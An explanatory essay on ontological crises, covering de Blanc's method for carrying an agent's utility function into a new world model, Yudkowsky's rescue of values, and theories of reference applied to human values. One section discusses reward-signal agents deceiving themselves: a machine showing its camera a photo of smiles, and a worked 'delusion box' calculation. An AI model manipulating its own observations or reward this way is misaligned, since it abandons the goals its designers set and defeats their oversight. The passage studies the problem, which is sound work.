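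De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The old model's matrix for moving right has a column for each starting square and a row for each destination:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
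|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **To 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **To 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **To 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's intuition is that it should now stand at the new right end. He thinks it might, at a stretch, stand one square short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random numbers and repeatedly making small changes that improve the total. The search got stuck in several places, and he published the best result of ten runs. The second column below gives the published φ. The third shows the translation of the agent's actual goal, which assigns a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 elsewhere. The last shows the translation of a more graded goal, which assigned the four old squares utilities of 0,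 1, 2 and 3.

| New square | Old square it matches | Right end only | Graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent with the original goal walks to the new right end, as de Blanc hoped. With the graded goal, the extra square in the middle gets 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2, or about 1.5, and everything else keeps its old value.

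De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is fair for the four old squares, because the two inner ones come back as themselves about 85% of the time and the end ones almost always do. It is less true of the five new squares. The middle one comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, less often than it comes back as the square on its left (0.360) or right (0.355). Some loss is unavoidable, because five states can't all stay distinct when they are translated into four and back.

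The simulation is also inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. An agent that steps right from the third of the five squares will certainly reach the fourth, but predicting this through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the fifth 0.50. So even in a corridor this small, the two models correspond only loosely, and the goal carries over mainly because it concerns the right end, which the sensors distinguish in both models.

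The looseness would matter more if the agent changed its mind again. Suppose it learned that there were four squares after all, and translated the graded goal back with φ⁻¹. The old squares would then be worth about 0, 1.12, 1.85 and 3, which keeps their order but brings the middle two closer together. An agent could avoid this by keeping a copy of its original goal and always translating from that.

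### No new best and no new worst

This method has a consequence that de Blanc doesn't mention. The probabilities that φ gives to a new state are never negative and add up to 1. Let M be the highest utility of any old state. Then

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(r|s)·U(r) ≤ Σ φ(r|s)·M = M

where the sums run over the old states r. So no new state can be better than the best old one, and by the same argument none can be worse than the worst. If the agent was indifferent between all the old states, it will be indifferent between all the new ones too.

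This rules out new wants of the kind that would support the change claim, because nothing an agent discovers can be worth more to it than the best thing it had already imagined. Columbus, in the earlier example, sailed because he valued the unknown continent at 15, more than anything he had thought of before. De Blanc's method would have valued it at 10 at most, the same as India, and the voyage would then have been worth at most 7, no more than staying at home. He could still have made new plans, just as the agent in the corridor sets out for a square it had never heard of.

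However, an agent can lose preferences this way. If the new model fits the old one so badly that φ maps every new state to nearly the same mixture of old states, the new utilities will all be close together, and an agent that used to care a great deal will hardly care what happens. Over a series of translations, the difference in utility between the best and worst states can shrink but never grow.

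Whether this is a merit depends on what one wants from the agent. De Blanc writes as someone who builds machines to get certain things done. A thermostat that learned about quantum fields and began to pursue a goal about them instead of controlling the temperature would be a bad thermostat. He even suggests that the programmer write a utility function for one model and, before switching the agent on, have a program translate it into every model the agent might later adopt. If that worked, the agent would have a version of its original goal in every model it adopted.

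For people, the bound looks too strict, and it rules out more than new values. Suppose the agent in the corridor valued distance from the left wall, with each step worth 1. Its utilities would be 0, 1, 2, 3 in the old corridor and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 in the new one, where the last square is four steps from the wall. The 4 involves no new value, but the translation can't produce it. If the agent had instead valued distance as a fraction of the corridor's length, the new utilities should be 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3, and the translation doesn't produce those either. The four old utilities fit both standards, so they can't be used to tell which one the agent held.

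Splitting an option into finer ones causes a similar problem. For the person choosing where to live, the old value of 6 for living inland was right if four-fifths of inland towns are on hillsides, worth 7, and the rest are in frost hollows, worth 2. But under de Blanc's bound, no new state can be worth more than 6, so a hillside town can't be worth 7. He treats new values as averages of old ones, whereas here the old value is an average of new ones, some of which will normally be higher than it.

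That second way of averaging is the rule in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which gives utilities to events described at any level of detail. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues along these lines against "reductive utility", roughly the idea that a utility function must apply to complete descriptions of the world. If utilities can attach to ordinary events such as living inland, an agent can have them without knowing the world's basic ingredients, and discovering new ingredients need not leave it without a goal. But the rule only requires that the values of the parts average out to the value of the whole, so it allows new values but doesn't determine them. A hollow at 2 and a hillside at 7 satisfy it, and so do a hollow at 10 and a hillside at 5.

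### What the matching leaves out

The total that de Blanc minimises doesn't include the utility function. His maps depend on how the two models predict movements and sensor readings, and the agent applies its goal only after the maps are complete. This prevents the agent from picking a translation because it makes the goal easier to satisfy. But the search may blur a distinction that is crucial to the goal to preserve one that is irrelevant to it.

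Suppose a collector's model has two states, one in which the painting on the wall is genuine and one in which it is a perfect forgery. The two states look and behave the same whatever anyone does, and neither ever turns into the other. The collector cares only about owning the genuine painting. A map that swaps the two states gets the same total as a map that keeps them in place, so the search could return either, and the collector might end up valuing forgeries instead. This could happen even if the new model were a copy of the old one, because the swap meets all three of de Blanc's requirements.

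So the structure of the two models doesn't always determine how to translate a goal. *Ontology identification* gives an example. A machine that wants diamonds learns about neutrons and finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than usual but form the same kinds of bonds. The machine has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, and its old goal doesn't settle this because it was defined without the concept of a neutron. The article concludes that moving a goal onto new concepts can involve a value judgment. If it does, an agent that completes the translation has made a new value judgment, even if every number stays within the old range.

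De Blanc himself states more practical limits. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it applies only to a certain class of models and is not computationally tractable for large ones. He says he meant to open the subject, and he leaves unresolved what to do about continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors.

### Goals about one's own sensations

De Blanc considers avoiding ontological crises altogether by defining the goal over percepts, the agent's own sensory inputs. An agent may change its mind about atoms, but it still receives the same kinds of signal. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise the reward it receives through an input channel, whatever it believes about the world beyond. Such an agent could replace its whole ontology and still want exactly what it wanted before, so a change of ontology need not be a change of values.

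De Blanc objects that this is the wrong thing to want. People who build machines care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a machine that is rewarded when smiling faces appear on its video feed. A sufficiently capable machine would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

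Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued more formally that many such agents would choose to deceive themselves. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains their argument, which gives the agent access to a "delusion box" that can replace its observations with any others it likes. Suppose that the box would bring a constant reward of 1, that honest work brings an average of 0.8, and that the agent gives a probability of p to the box's existing. Trying the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). The box wins once p is above about 0.83, and by exploring the agent can push p as close to 1 as it likes. (Hibbard notes that the arguments fall short of complete proofs.)

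Hibbard points out that people don't generally seem to be like this. As he writes, he can't see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is glad of it. He cares about the dogs as represented in his model of the world, not about seeing or hearing them, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of how they are. He proposes building machines that work the same way. The designer describes the objects that matter, perhaps with text and pictures, and the machine looks for something in its learned model that fits the description. He uses two examples to show how this can remove the motive for self-deception. But the description may fit nothing in the model, and then the machine either fails or keeps looking, so ontological crises are possible again.

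People may have both kinds of values. De Blanc thinks that humans and other animals rely partly on something like a reward signal. A person's dislike of toothache, for example, would presumably survive any change in what they believe about teeth. But a person could hardly keep wanting their dogs to be happy without some concept of a dog.

### Quantities that any good model contains

Later writers mostly describe the general problem as unsolved. Soares calls de Blanc's treatment preliminary, and *ontology identification* says there are no candidate formulas for moving a goal into a new ontology as common sense would. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties that face an agent smaller than its world, still lists ontological crises among them in its chapter on world-models. Pärnpuu doubts that there is a single problem to solve. Some cases are easy because a law connects the old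 concept to the new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Others are hard because the old concept corresponds to many arrangements in the new model, or to nothing that matches it well.

A mathematical result by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, helps to identify some of the easier cases. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden quantities. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its hidden quantity is a function of the other agent's, so that anyone who knows the second can work out the first. The answer is that the first agent's quantity must satisfy two conditions:

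- *Mediation*: once one knows the quantity, learning about either part of the world says nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: one can work out the quantity from either part alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. An observer can determine the temperature from any fair-sized portion of the gas and, once they know it, can learn practically nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of a distant one.

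The theorem assumes that the other agent's quantity also satisfies mediation. Redundancy is then necessary because the other agent might use an odd but permissible model whose hidden quantity is the complete state of the first portion of gas. The temperature can be recovered from that model only if it can be recovered from the first portion alone. By the same argument, it must also be recoverable from the second portion alone. The result also tolerates small errors. Someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often will usually get the same answer from another 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer, where a full bit would be complete ignorance.

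Wentworth and Lorell write about concepts, not goals, but their result bears on the machine that had to keep a room at 20°C. Its designers caused the problem by defining temperature in terms of atoms. If they had stated the goal in terms of temperature itself, any new model that predicted the air in the room equally well, and fully explained how the air's parts were related, would contain enough information to work out the temperature. Each new state would get the utility of its own temperature, rather than an average over old states that it only resembles. The machine still wouldn't acquire any new preferences, because two states with the same temperature would always tie. But a rule about temperature can also apply to temperatures that nobody expected, so it avoids the problem with the list of four numbers.

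The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and many quantities don't satisfy its conditions. For example, collectors care whether a painting is genuine or a perfect forgery, but this doesn't satisfy the conditions because, by definition, nothing anyone can observe reveals the difference.

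## When the thing valued turns out to be something else, or nothing

Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake. They would want the world itself to be warm, not only to feel warm in a coat, just as people want their friends to be happy and not only to seem happy. Then scientists show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. No single particle is warm, and imagining particles moving, however fast, doesn't produce a warm feeling.

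In *Rescuing the utility function*, on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends that when science shows heat to consist of parts, people conclude that they have had heat all along, rather than despair that there is no such thing. His default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X, so anyone who preferred warm summers to cold winters will go on preferring them. A *rescue*, in this sense, moves a value from an old concept to whatever plays its part in the new ontology.

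He thinks that emotions naturally attach to the picture of the world we are born with, in which warmth is a basic quality, so particles stir little feeling in us. People can compensate by making a habit of imagining warmth whenever they picture fast particles. Nobody feels cheated on noticing that a sock is only woven threads, and heat is nearly as easy to accept once one sees how it works. Fast particles bump into slow ones and speed them up, which is why heat flows from hot things to cold ones.

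Happiness is a harder case, because nobody can yet explain in the same detail how firing neurons amount to it. Yudkowsky thinks the same rule should apply anyway. But seeing how the parts make up the whole is also the best evidence that they do, so someone who doubts that happiness is just neurons firing can accept his rule and deny that it applies here.

### A rule that consistency cannot supply

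Yudkowsky offers his rule as a norm, not as a fact about heat or human psychology. Physics contains no basic quality of heat. A person who says in despair that "there is really no such thing as heat" is adding to this fact the view that only basic things are worth caring about. Physics doesn't imply that view or the rescue. Two people can therefore accept the same account of heat and go on to value different things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a change of ontology simply is a change of values.

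Yudkowsky imagines a person who still feels drawn to warmth but doesn't know how to feel about the moving particles it consists of. This person could resolve the tension by losing all feeling for warmth, or by coming to feel about moving particles as they once felt about warmth. Yudkowsky admits that consistency gives no reason to prefer either outcome, since both would leave the person consistent and content to stay that way. Someone who no longer cares about warmth would be no more moved by arguments for it than most people are by arguments for filling the universe with paperclips.

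Yudkowsky appeals to the person who is still confused. He suggests that it isn't especially sensible to become an agent whose utility function assigns zero to everything, and hopes that this seems right to someone who hasn't yet settled on any rules. He also takes some comfort in people's inability to rewrite their own minds, since someone who has half decided to stop caring will still have the old feelings and may change their mind. This appeal is strongest when the alternative is to care about nothing. It is weaker for someone who would lose one value among many, because they could stop valuing warmth, for example, and still have plenty to live for.

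One could ask whether the "should" in his rule needs rescuing too. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *By Which It May Be Judged*, discusses a speech from a Terry Pratchett novel in which Death challenges his granddaughter to grind up the universe and find one atom of justice. Yudkowsky answers that we judge the universe by comparing it with a standard that isn't in it, much as we use numbers to compare heaps of apples. If justice is like numbers in this respect, no discovery about what the world is made of could remove it, but people would still have to work out which of many possible standards they had meant by "justice".

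The rule gives less guidance when an old concept covered two things. Suppose people had valued the heat of chillies and the heat of fires together, as warmth. A fire is hot because its particles move fast, but a chilli tastes hot even when it is cold. By default, people would go on valuing both, now as two kinds of warmth. Yudkowsky allows that they might instead change how they feel about one of them on learning how different the two are. They could also look for something the two have in common, such as the nerve receptor that responds both to scalding heat and to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. But that wouldn't capture what they valued, because the receptor is in the body and they wanted the world to be warm.

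### Values built on a mistake

Many physicists thought heat was a fluid called caloric before they settled on moving particles. Yudkowsky imagines someone who had adopted the caloric theory and decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, it seems better for them to go back to the feelings about warmth they had before the theory and attach those to what heat really is. Yudkowsky calls this "rewind and rescue". It would be silly to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that instead.

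He makes the same suggestion to a person who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stopped believing in God. They could lament the gap, find the nearest thing to a God and obey it, or return to the feelings that made the theory attractive and work out what those feelings are about. He thinks the last option is the most appealing, though each would be consistent. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who couldn't take that option. They have an inborn sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right, and no earlier feelings to return to, so on learning that she isn't omniscient they might settle for a queen who knows a lot.

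Rewinding can discard good values, because some of them arose partly from mistakes. Many people think everyone should have rights, and Yudkowsky suggests that we may have arrived at this partly by believing that God created all souls equal. Christian theology does seem to have helped turn people against slavery. An unbeliever who rewound every value with a mistake in its past might have to give up the belief in universal rights and hope that kinder instincts would lead back to it.

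Yudkowsky leaves open which moral theories to keep. Keeping only the underlying feelings might produce people who are selfish and rather angry, while keeping every theory might produce incoherent claims about who is going to Hell. One could reply that the history of a value matters less than what supports it now. Someone whose great-grandparents opposed slavery because of their beliefs about souls may oppose it because of what it does to slaves, in which case giving up those beliefs would be no reason to reconsider.

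### Valuing in one picture and predicting in another

Most people who learn physics never try to rescue their values. *Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) explains why, beginning with a robot that collects spare change around a house. When a prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with particle physics, the robot faces an ontological crisis and crashes.

Dai points out that people also value things in everyday terms. In their working picture of the world, they treat themselves, other people and dumb matter as basic, and they represent pain rather like a label attached to a person. A person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest, whereas a machine whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

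According to Dai, people who learn physics keep this picture and the values that go with it, and consult the physics when they need a better prediction. A doctor may choose a dose by thinking about how morphine binds to receptors, but her goal is for the patient to stop hurting. Dai calls this clever because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles are pain. His account also weakens an argument that values easily survive a change of ontology. Physics students do mostly keep their friends and their taste in music, but if Dai is right, they have added a new ontology for predicting and never moved their values into it.

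He doubts that the arrangement will last if minds can copy themselves or merge, since there may then be no clear answer to which object is "self". A commenter on his post suggests a way to translate the old values without defining pain in terms of particles. Let *w* be a complete physical description of a situation, *m*(*w*) the everyday picture that a person would form of it, and *v* the value they put on that picture. Then

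value of *w* = *v*(*m*(*w*))

If *m* turns a certain arrangement of particles into "Ann is in pain" and *v* gives this −5, the arrangement is worth −5. But people form false pictures. If Ann is a good actor pretending to be in pain, *m* will still produce "Ann is in pain". To fix this, one would have to say which pictures are accurate, and that requires some idea of what pain is. The formula also doesn't help with merged minds, since nobody knows what picture to form of them.

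Dai is also less confident than Yudkowsky that everything will turn out normally. He says evolution put our everyday concepts together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate them, and people who dislike moral arbitrariness may have good reason for their angst. Another commenter objects that the problem is having too many translations. If the robot only has to keep collecting change in the house it was made for, many different new goals would work. But having to choose among many equally good translations would still trouble someone who dislikes arbitrariness.

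### The missing cake

In *What's a good ontology?*, Constantin takes de Blanc's work to imply that small changes of ontology should leave the structure of utility functions nearly the same. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about artificial intelligence, goes further and argues that real values survive every change of ontology.

Ruthenis gives the example of a boy on his way home from school, looking forward to the cake his mother promised to bake. He gets home and finds that she was too busy. He is disappointed and might bake one himself, but he likes cake as much as ever. Ruthenis thinks that a believer who loses their faith is in the same position. They would still value God if there were one, and have only learned that the world is less to their liking than they thought.

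If they do seem to change, he has three explanations. Perhaps they valued faith itself, in which case they will refuse to give it up. Perhaps they valued something that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, and will now look for that elsewhere. Or perhaps they wanted true beliefs and had thought this was one.

One objection is that cake is a single good thing among others, whereas for some believers God is what makes other things good. The boy's friends and games don't lose their value when there is no cake. Suppose that a believer values honesty at 6 and mercy at 8, but only because God wills them. We could write the value of each as

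*G* × (its value if God wills it)

where *G* is 1 if God exists and 0 if not. When the believer loses their faith, both values fall to 0. Ruthenis accepts this result, and says that the universe is simply worthless to such a person. He could add that the rule itself hasn't changed. But this protects his claim at a price, since someone whose values have "survived" in this way no longer prefers honesty to fraud.

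A comment on *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a less drastic case. A believer cares first about not displeasing God, and about everything else only to break ties. Two actions almost always differ slightly in how likely they are to displease God, so the other concerns almost never affect what the believer does. If the believer loses faith, those concerns decide everything. By Ruthenis's standard this person has kept their ranking, yet they may live quite differently. Dai thinks loss of faith is hardly an ontological crisis, because the new picture is the old one with the number of gods set to zero.

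Probably few believers rank things in either way. Religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, and those who lose their faith seldom become indifferent to fraud. Ruthenis can say that these former believers valued honesty all along and were wrong about why, while a critic can say that they have built new values to replace the old ones. Their honesty after losing their faith supports both accounts equally.

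Ruthenis's denial may be a definition rather than a finding. He suggests that we might define values as whatever survives a change of ontology, in which case nothing could count against him, because anything that changed would not have been a value. Constantin's claim can also be made true by definition, by counting the agent's concepts as part of its values. The choice between these definitions determines whether we say a believer's values have changed, but it doesn't affect what we predict the believer will do.

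The cake suggests a way to test Ruthenis's denial. If someone puts a cake in front of the boy next week, he will eat it. We could ask former believers what they would do if they became convinced that God existed after all. Some would go back to worshipping, as Ruthenis would predict. Others say they would not worship God even then, and if they mean it, their values have changed by his own standard. But we would have to find out whether losing their belief caused the change. They may have spent years among unbelievers, or come to think badly of what scripture says God did. Former believers also still have the concept of God, just as people who don't believe in unicorns still have the concept of a unicorn, so even a clear result would apply mostly to changes in what people think exists.

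### Exchanging old values for simpler ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, by contrast, thinks people do replace their final values. *Value systematization* describes how an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake might decide that it matters only because it usually makes people better off, and begin to lie when lying would do more good.

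Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the preservation of one's existing values and goals. He gives no formula, but a toy example can illustrate it. Suppose someone holds six moral rules and finds one principle that agrees with them in every case except one, where they were sure the rules were right. Each rule or principle adds 1 penalty point for complexity, giving up the verdict they were sure of adds *c* points, and the lower total is better. Keeping the rules totals 6 and switching totals 1 + *c*, so they should switch if *c* is less than 5. Two people with the same six rules can therefore end up with different values because one of them is more reluctant to give up an old verdict.

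A new ontology can alter this trade. Ngo says that we should judge how simple a value is by the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world, and that it seems bizarre to value doing what God wants if one doesn't believe in any gods. "Do what God wants" is simple for a believer, who needs the concept of God anyway. An unbeliever would have to maintain a whole theology just to keep this value. So a change in how someone explains the world can make a value harder to keep without showing that it was false or giving them anything new to enjoy.

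In the comments, Ruthenis objects that this gives nobody a reason to switch. If I value X, Y and Z for their own sake and learn that they all follow from W, I still value X, Y and Z, and W is at most a useful shortcut. He thinks apparent systematization is mostly translation between levels of detail. The value of a large-scale situation is the probability-weighted average of the values of the detailed situations it might consist of, as with living inland in the earlier example.

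Suppose I care only about two friends, and assign a value of 10 to each of them being well off. Each has a 0.9 chance of being well off in a boom and a 0.6 chance in a slump, so a boom is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 to me and a slump is worth 12. I may talk as if I cared about the economy, but I would lose interest in it if my friends moved abroad. Ruthenis grants that real people sometimes forget this and come to care about the economy itself, which he attributes to a tendency of human values to drift.

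Ngo replies that the old values are often too vague to keep. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wrong to save the five by pushing someone in front of it. They also think it makes no moral difference whether one uses a lever or one's hands. These beliefs conflict, and until people do some moral philosophy there may be no answer about which to give up. Ruthenis points out that people do choose when their rules conflict, which suggests that they give the rules some weight. He gives the example of someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute. Learning what the gear does in the machine gives that person no reason to want anything else.

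Each of them seems right about his own example. "Once a minute" was already precise, but "no lying" wasn't, so a person may have to refine it, as Ammann's Clara refined her idea of honesty. They needn't adopt a simpler principle to do this. Another commenter suggests that a person could go by feel and add exceptions, so that their rules become more detailed with practice, as a chess player's do. Ngo agrees that the drive to simplify is uneven. He thinks it is strongest in morality, and notes that people rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food.

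### Which values last

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what would happen if people kept improving their ontologies and reformulating their values to fit. Very different values might converge, or very similar ones might diverge.

Suppose an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a hedonic utilitarian, who cares about everyone's, both come to accept Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. This changes little for the utilitarian. But the egoist no longer has a single "future self" to look after, and may move closer to the utilitarian by beginning to care somewhat about people they used to ignore but now see as partly themselves.

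Suppose two people both refuse to coerce others. They come to think of a mind as a group of parts that want different things, and notice that guilt is one way for the moral part to push the others around. One decides that this isn't really coercion, while the other decides that it is and becomes gentler with themselves and perhaps less dutiful. They began with the same value and learned the same thing, and neither answer seems unreasonable, so the new ontology can't have determined their new values by itself.

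Some values may last longer because they are about how to settle questions. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) gives the example of wanting a parliamentary system of government. Someone with this value wants people to debate and vote on whatever comes up, including things nobody has thought of yet, rather than wanting any particular budget or law. The value therefore needs no translation when someone discovers a new kind of thing to have laws about. But a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology may lose control to people who can, and then the value loses its influence even if it still applies. The concept of a voter could also fail. A comment on *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that uploading, which means transferring a human mind to a computer, could be a problem for anyone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally. If a voter could make a thousand copies of herself, people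 who believe in one person, one vote would have to decide whether each copy gets a vote.

### What the word referred to

In many of these cases, whether the value survives depends on what the old concept referred to. *Ah Motiva 2* argues that valuing something requires being able to refer to it. A person who values blueberries has learned to pick them out by sight and touch, but their concept is meant to refer to the berries as they really are, including whatever people have yet to discover about them. Philosophers disagree about how reference works, and their theories have different implications for which values survive.

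Suppose a nurse cares about her patients' souls. She believes a soul is an immaterial thing that thinks and feels, keeps the body alive, and outlives it. Then she becomes convinced that nothing in her patients is immaterial or will outlive their bodies.

On the description theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Nothing fits her description of a soul, so "soul" refers to nothing, and her value has nothing to transfer to. *Science-informed normativity* says that most of us would call it irrational to stop believing that souls are a meaningful concept and still value them, and on this theory we would be right. A looser version lets a word refer to whatever fits enough of the description. A living brain thinks, feels and helps keep the body alive, so it might qualify, unless immortality was the part of the description that mattered most to her.

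In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can be badly wrong about a thing and still be talking about it. On their view, many words refer to the stuff or process that people were in contact with when they began to use the word, not to whatever fits their description of it. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H₂O, and Putnam argued that a liquid on another planet with the same taste but a different composition would not be water. The people who spoke of souls were in contact with other people who thought and felt. If so, "soul" referred all along to whatever in them did the thinking and feeling, and the nurse's value carries over even though her theory of what she cared about was false.

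Kripke similarly argued that people pick out heat by how it feels, but that heat is the motion of molecules. People who valued warmth were therefore already valuing the motion of molecules, which supports Yudkowsky's rescue. His norm is still needed, however, because someone could accept this and decide to stop valuing that motion.

In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao notes that critics say the causal theory makes reference too easy. Chemists once thought that burning things give off phlogiston. Burning things actually take up oxygen, so a crude causal theory might imply that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen. The consequences for values can be worse. A witch-hunter has been in contact with the women he accuses. If "witch" refers to them, his hatred of witches still applies to them after he learns that there is no magic. It would be much better to say that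 there were never any witches, so he has nobody left to hate.

Hao defends a mixed theory, in which a scientific term refers through a causal description, and argues that such a description can stay exactly true when the theory changes if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. This kind of theory gives better results when applied to values. "Whatever in a living person produces thought and feeling" is true of something, so the nurse keeps her value, while "a woman who causes illness by magic" is true of nobody. But the result depends on which description one picks, since "whatever in a person survives death" would have left the nurse's value without an object.

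A word could also refer to two things at once. Hartry Field proposed this in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), using the word "mass" as his example. Newton's followers thought that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. In relativity, relativistic mass fits the first statement and proper mass fits the second, but no single quantity fits both. At six-tenths of the speed of light, a body's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass, but at the speed of an airliner the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton's followers had no reason to choose between them. Field concluded that their word referred partially to each. On his account, a statement they made about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

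"Soul" may be like this. Aristotle thought that plants have souls, because they are alive, and that human souls can also think. The nurse's word could refer partly to what keeps a patient alive and partly to what thinks and feels. Most of her patients have both, but some have permanently lost consciousness while their hearts still beat. Suppose she used to value each patient's soul at 10.

| Theory of reference | What "soul" referred to | Value for a conscious patient | Value for a permanently unconscious patient |
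|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing | None carries over | None carries over |
| Causal | Whatever thinks and feels | 10 | 0 |
| Partial reference | Both what keeps the body alive and what thinks and feels | 10 | 10 or 0, with nothing to decide between them |

On the theory of partial reference, her value carries over intact for nearly everyone she looks after. Even careful translation gives no answer for the unconscious patient, because her old concept never distinguished the two things. If she decides that thought and feeling are what matter, she has kept most of her old value and added something to it.

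These theories are about what her word referred to, so none of them can settle what she should care about. It would be more useful to know how she would have answered beforehand if asked whether she would still want to sit with a dying patient when nothing of the patient would survive. If she would have said yes without hesitation, her concern didn't depend on immortality, whatever "soul" meant. She might well have had no answer if asked about patients who were alive but would never wake.

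## Moral and social concepts that communities gain or lose

A concept can help create the thing that people then want. For example, a tenant's right to a month's notice exists because a legislature passed a law, courts apply it, and landlords expect them to. If all these people lost the idea, the tenant would lose the right. Planets don't depend on concepts in this way, since Saturn had rings before anyone saw them.

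This matters for Constantin's other example in *What's a good ontology?*, that nobody can put civil rights first without thinking they exist. "Civil rights" can mean rights that the law grants, or moral rights that people have whatever the law says. The claim is false for legal rights. When four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960, no federal law obliged the shop to serve them. Congress passed one in 1964, partly because of protests like theirs. Like the people who built the first aeroplane, the protesters could make a legal right their priority because it didn't exist yet.

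The example is more convincing if "rights" means moral rights, since the students presumably believed that they had a moral right to equal treatment and wanted the law to respect it. But people can also campaign for civil rights without this belief. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that only law creates rights, and he called natural and imprescriptible rights "nonsense upon stilts". Yet he wanted to give far more people the vote, because he expected this to make them happier. Bentham and the students both had the concept of a right, so to see what difference the concept makes, we need to consider people who lack it.

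### Life in Nowheresville

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Joel Feinberg (1970) imagines Nowheresville, a society without rights. Its citizens are at least as kind as we are, and they have duties. Motorists stop at red lights because the law requires it, but they don't owe this to each other, so when two cars collide neither driver has a grievance against the other. A servant who works unusually well may deserve a reward and is grateful to get one, but doesn't complain if it never comes. People make promises and contracts, but they owe it to God or a sovereign to keep them, not to the person they made the promise to. Feinberg compares this to a small boy who has kicked his brother and will happily apologise to his father, who punished him, but bitterly resents having to apologise to his brother.

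The people of Nowheresville can't claim anything as their due, though Feinberg allows that they might use force or trickery to get what they want. A man whose neighbour has taken his dinner can want it back and snatch it back, but he can't demand it as his. In our world, a creditor can insist on payment, complain if it doesn't come, or let the debtor off. Nobody in Nowheresville can let a debtor off, because the debt was never owed to them. The concept of a right therefore lets people want at least two new things: to receive something because it is their due, and to give up something that is their due.

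Feinberg thinks that being able to make claims is what lets people look others in the eye and respect themselves. *Claims and self-respect*, a set of teaching notes on his paper, asks why being able to criticise wouldn't be enough. The man could tell his neighbour that taking the dinner was greedy and cruel. Perhaps that would be enough for self-respect, but criticising isn't the same as claiming. Any passer-by could criticise the neighbour just as well, but not everyone can make a claim. As Feinberg points out, anyone can say that an umbrella is yours, but only you or someone acting for you can claim it.

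It is harder to tell whether people want rights for their own sake or for the protection they give. We could apply the same substitution test as with the steam engines. Suppose the people of Nowheresville are so reliably kind that everyone gets whatever rights would have secured. Someone who wanted only protection should be content to move there. Feinberg thinks such a place would still lack something important, and many readers will agree. But most of his readers grew up with rights, and some may simply doubt that the kindness would last.

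### A misfortune or a wrong

Most people have some idea of rights, but they may not apply it to themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman named Vasanti who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad, but that women who depended on men had to put up with it. She didn't think of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and by the time Nussbaum wrote about her, she and another woman, Kokila, spent much of their time helping battered women report their cases and goading the police to act.

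Vasanti had presumably always wanted the abuse to stop, and her husband could have satisfied that want by falling ill or moving away. The concept of a violation let her also want other people to treat what he did as an offence against her, which his illness wouldn't have achieved. The best evidence that she came to value this kind of redress is that she worked for it after she had left him, when police reports about other women's husbands did little for her own safety. Someone who thinks she gained no new value could answer that she had always felt for other battered women and had now found an effective way to help them.

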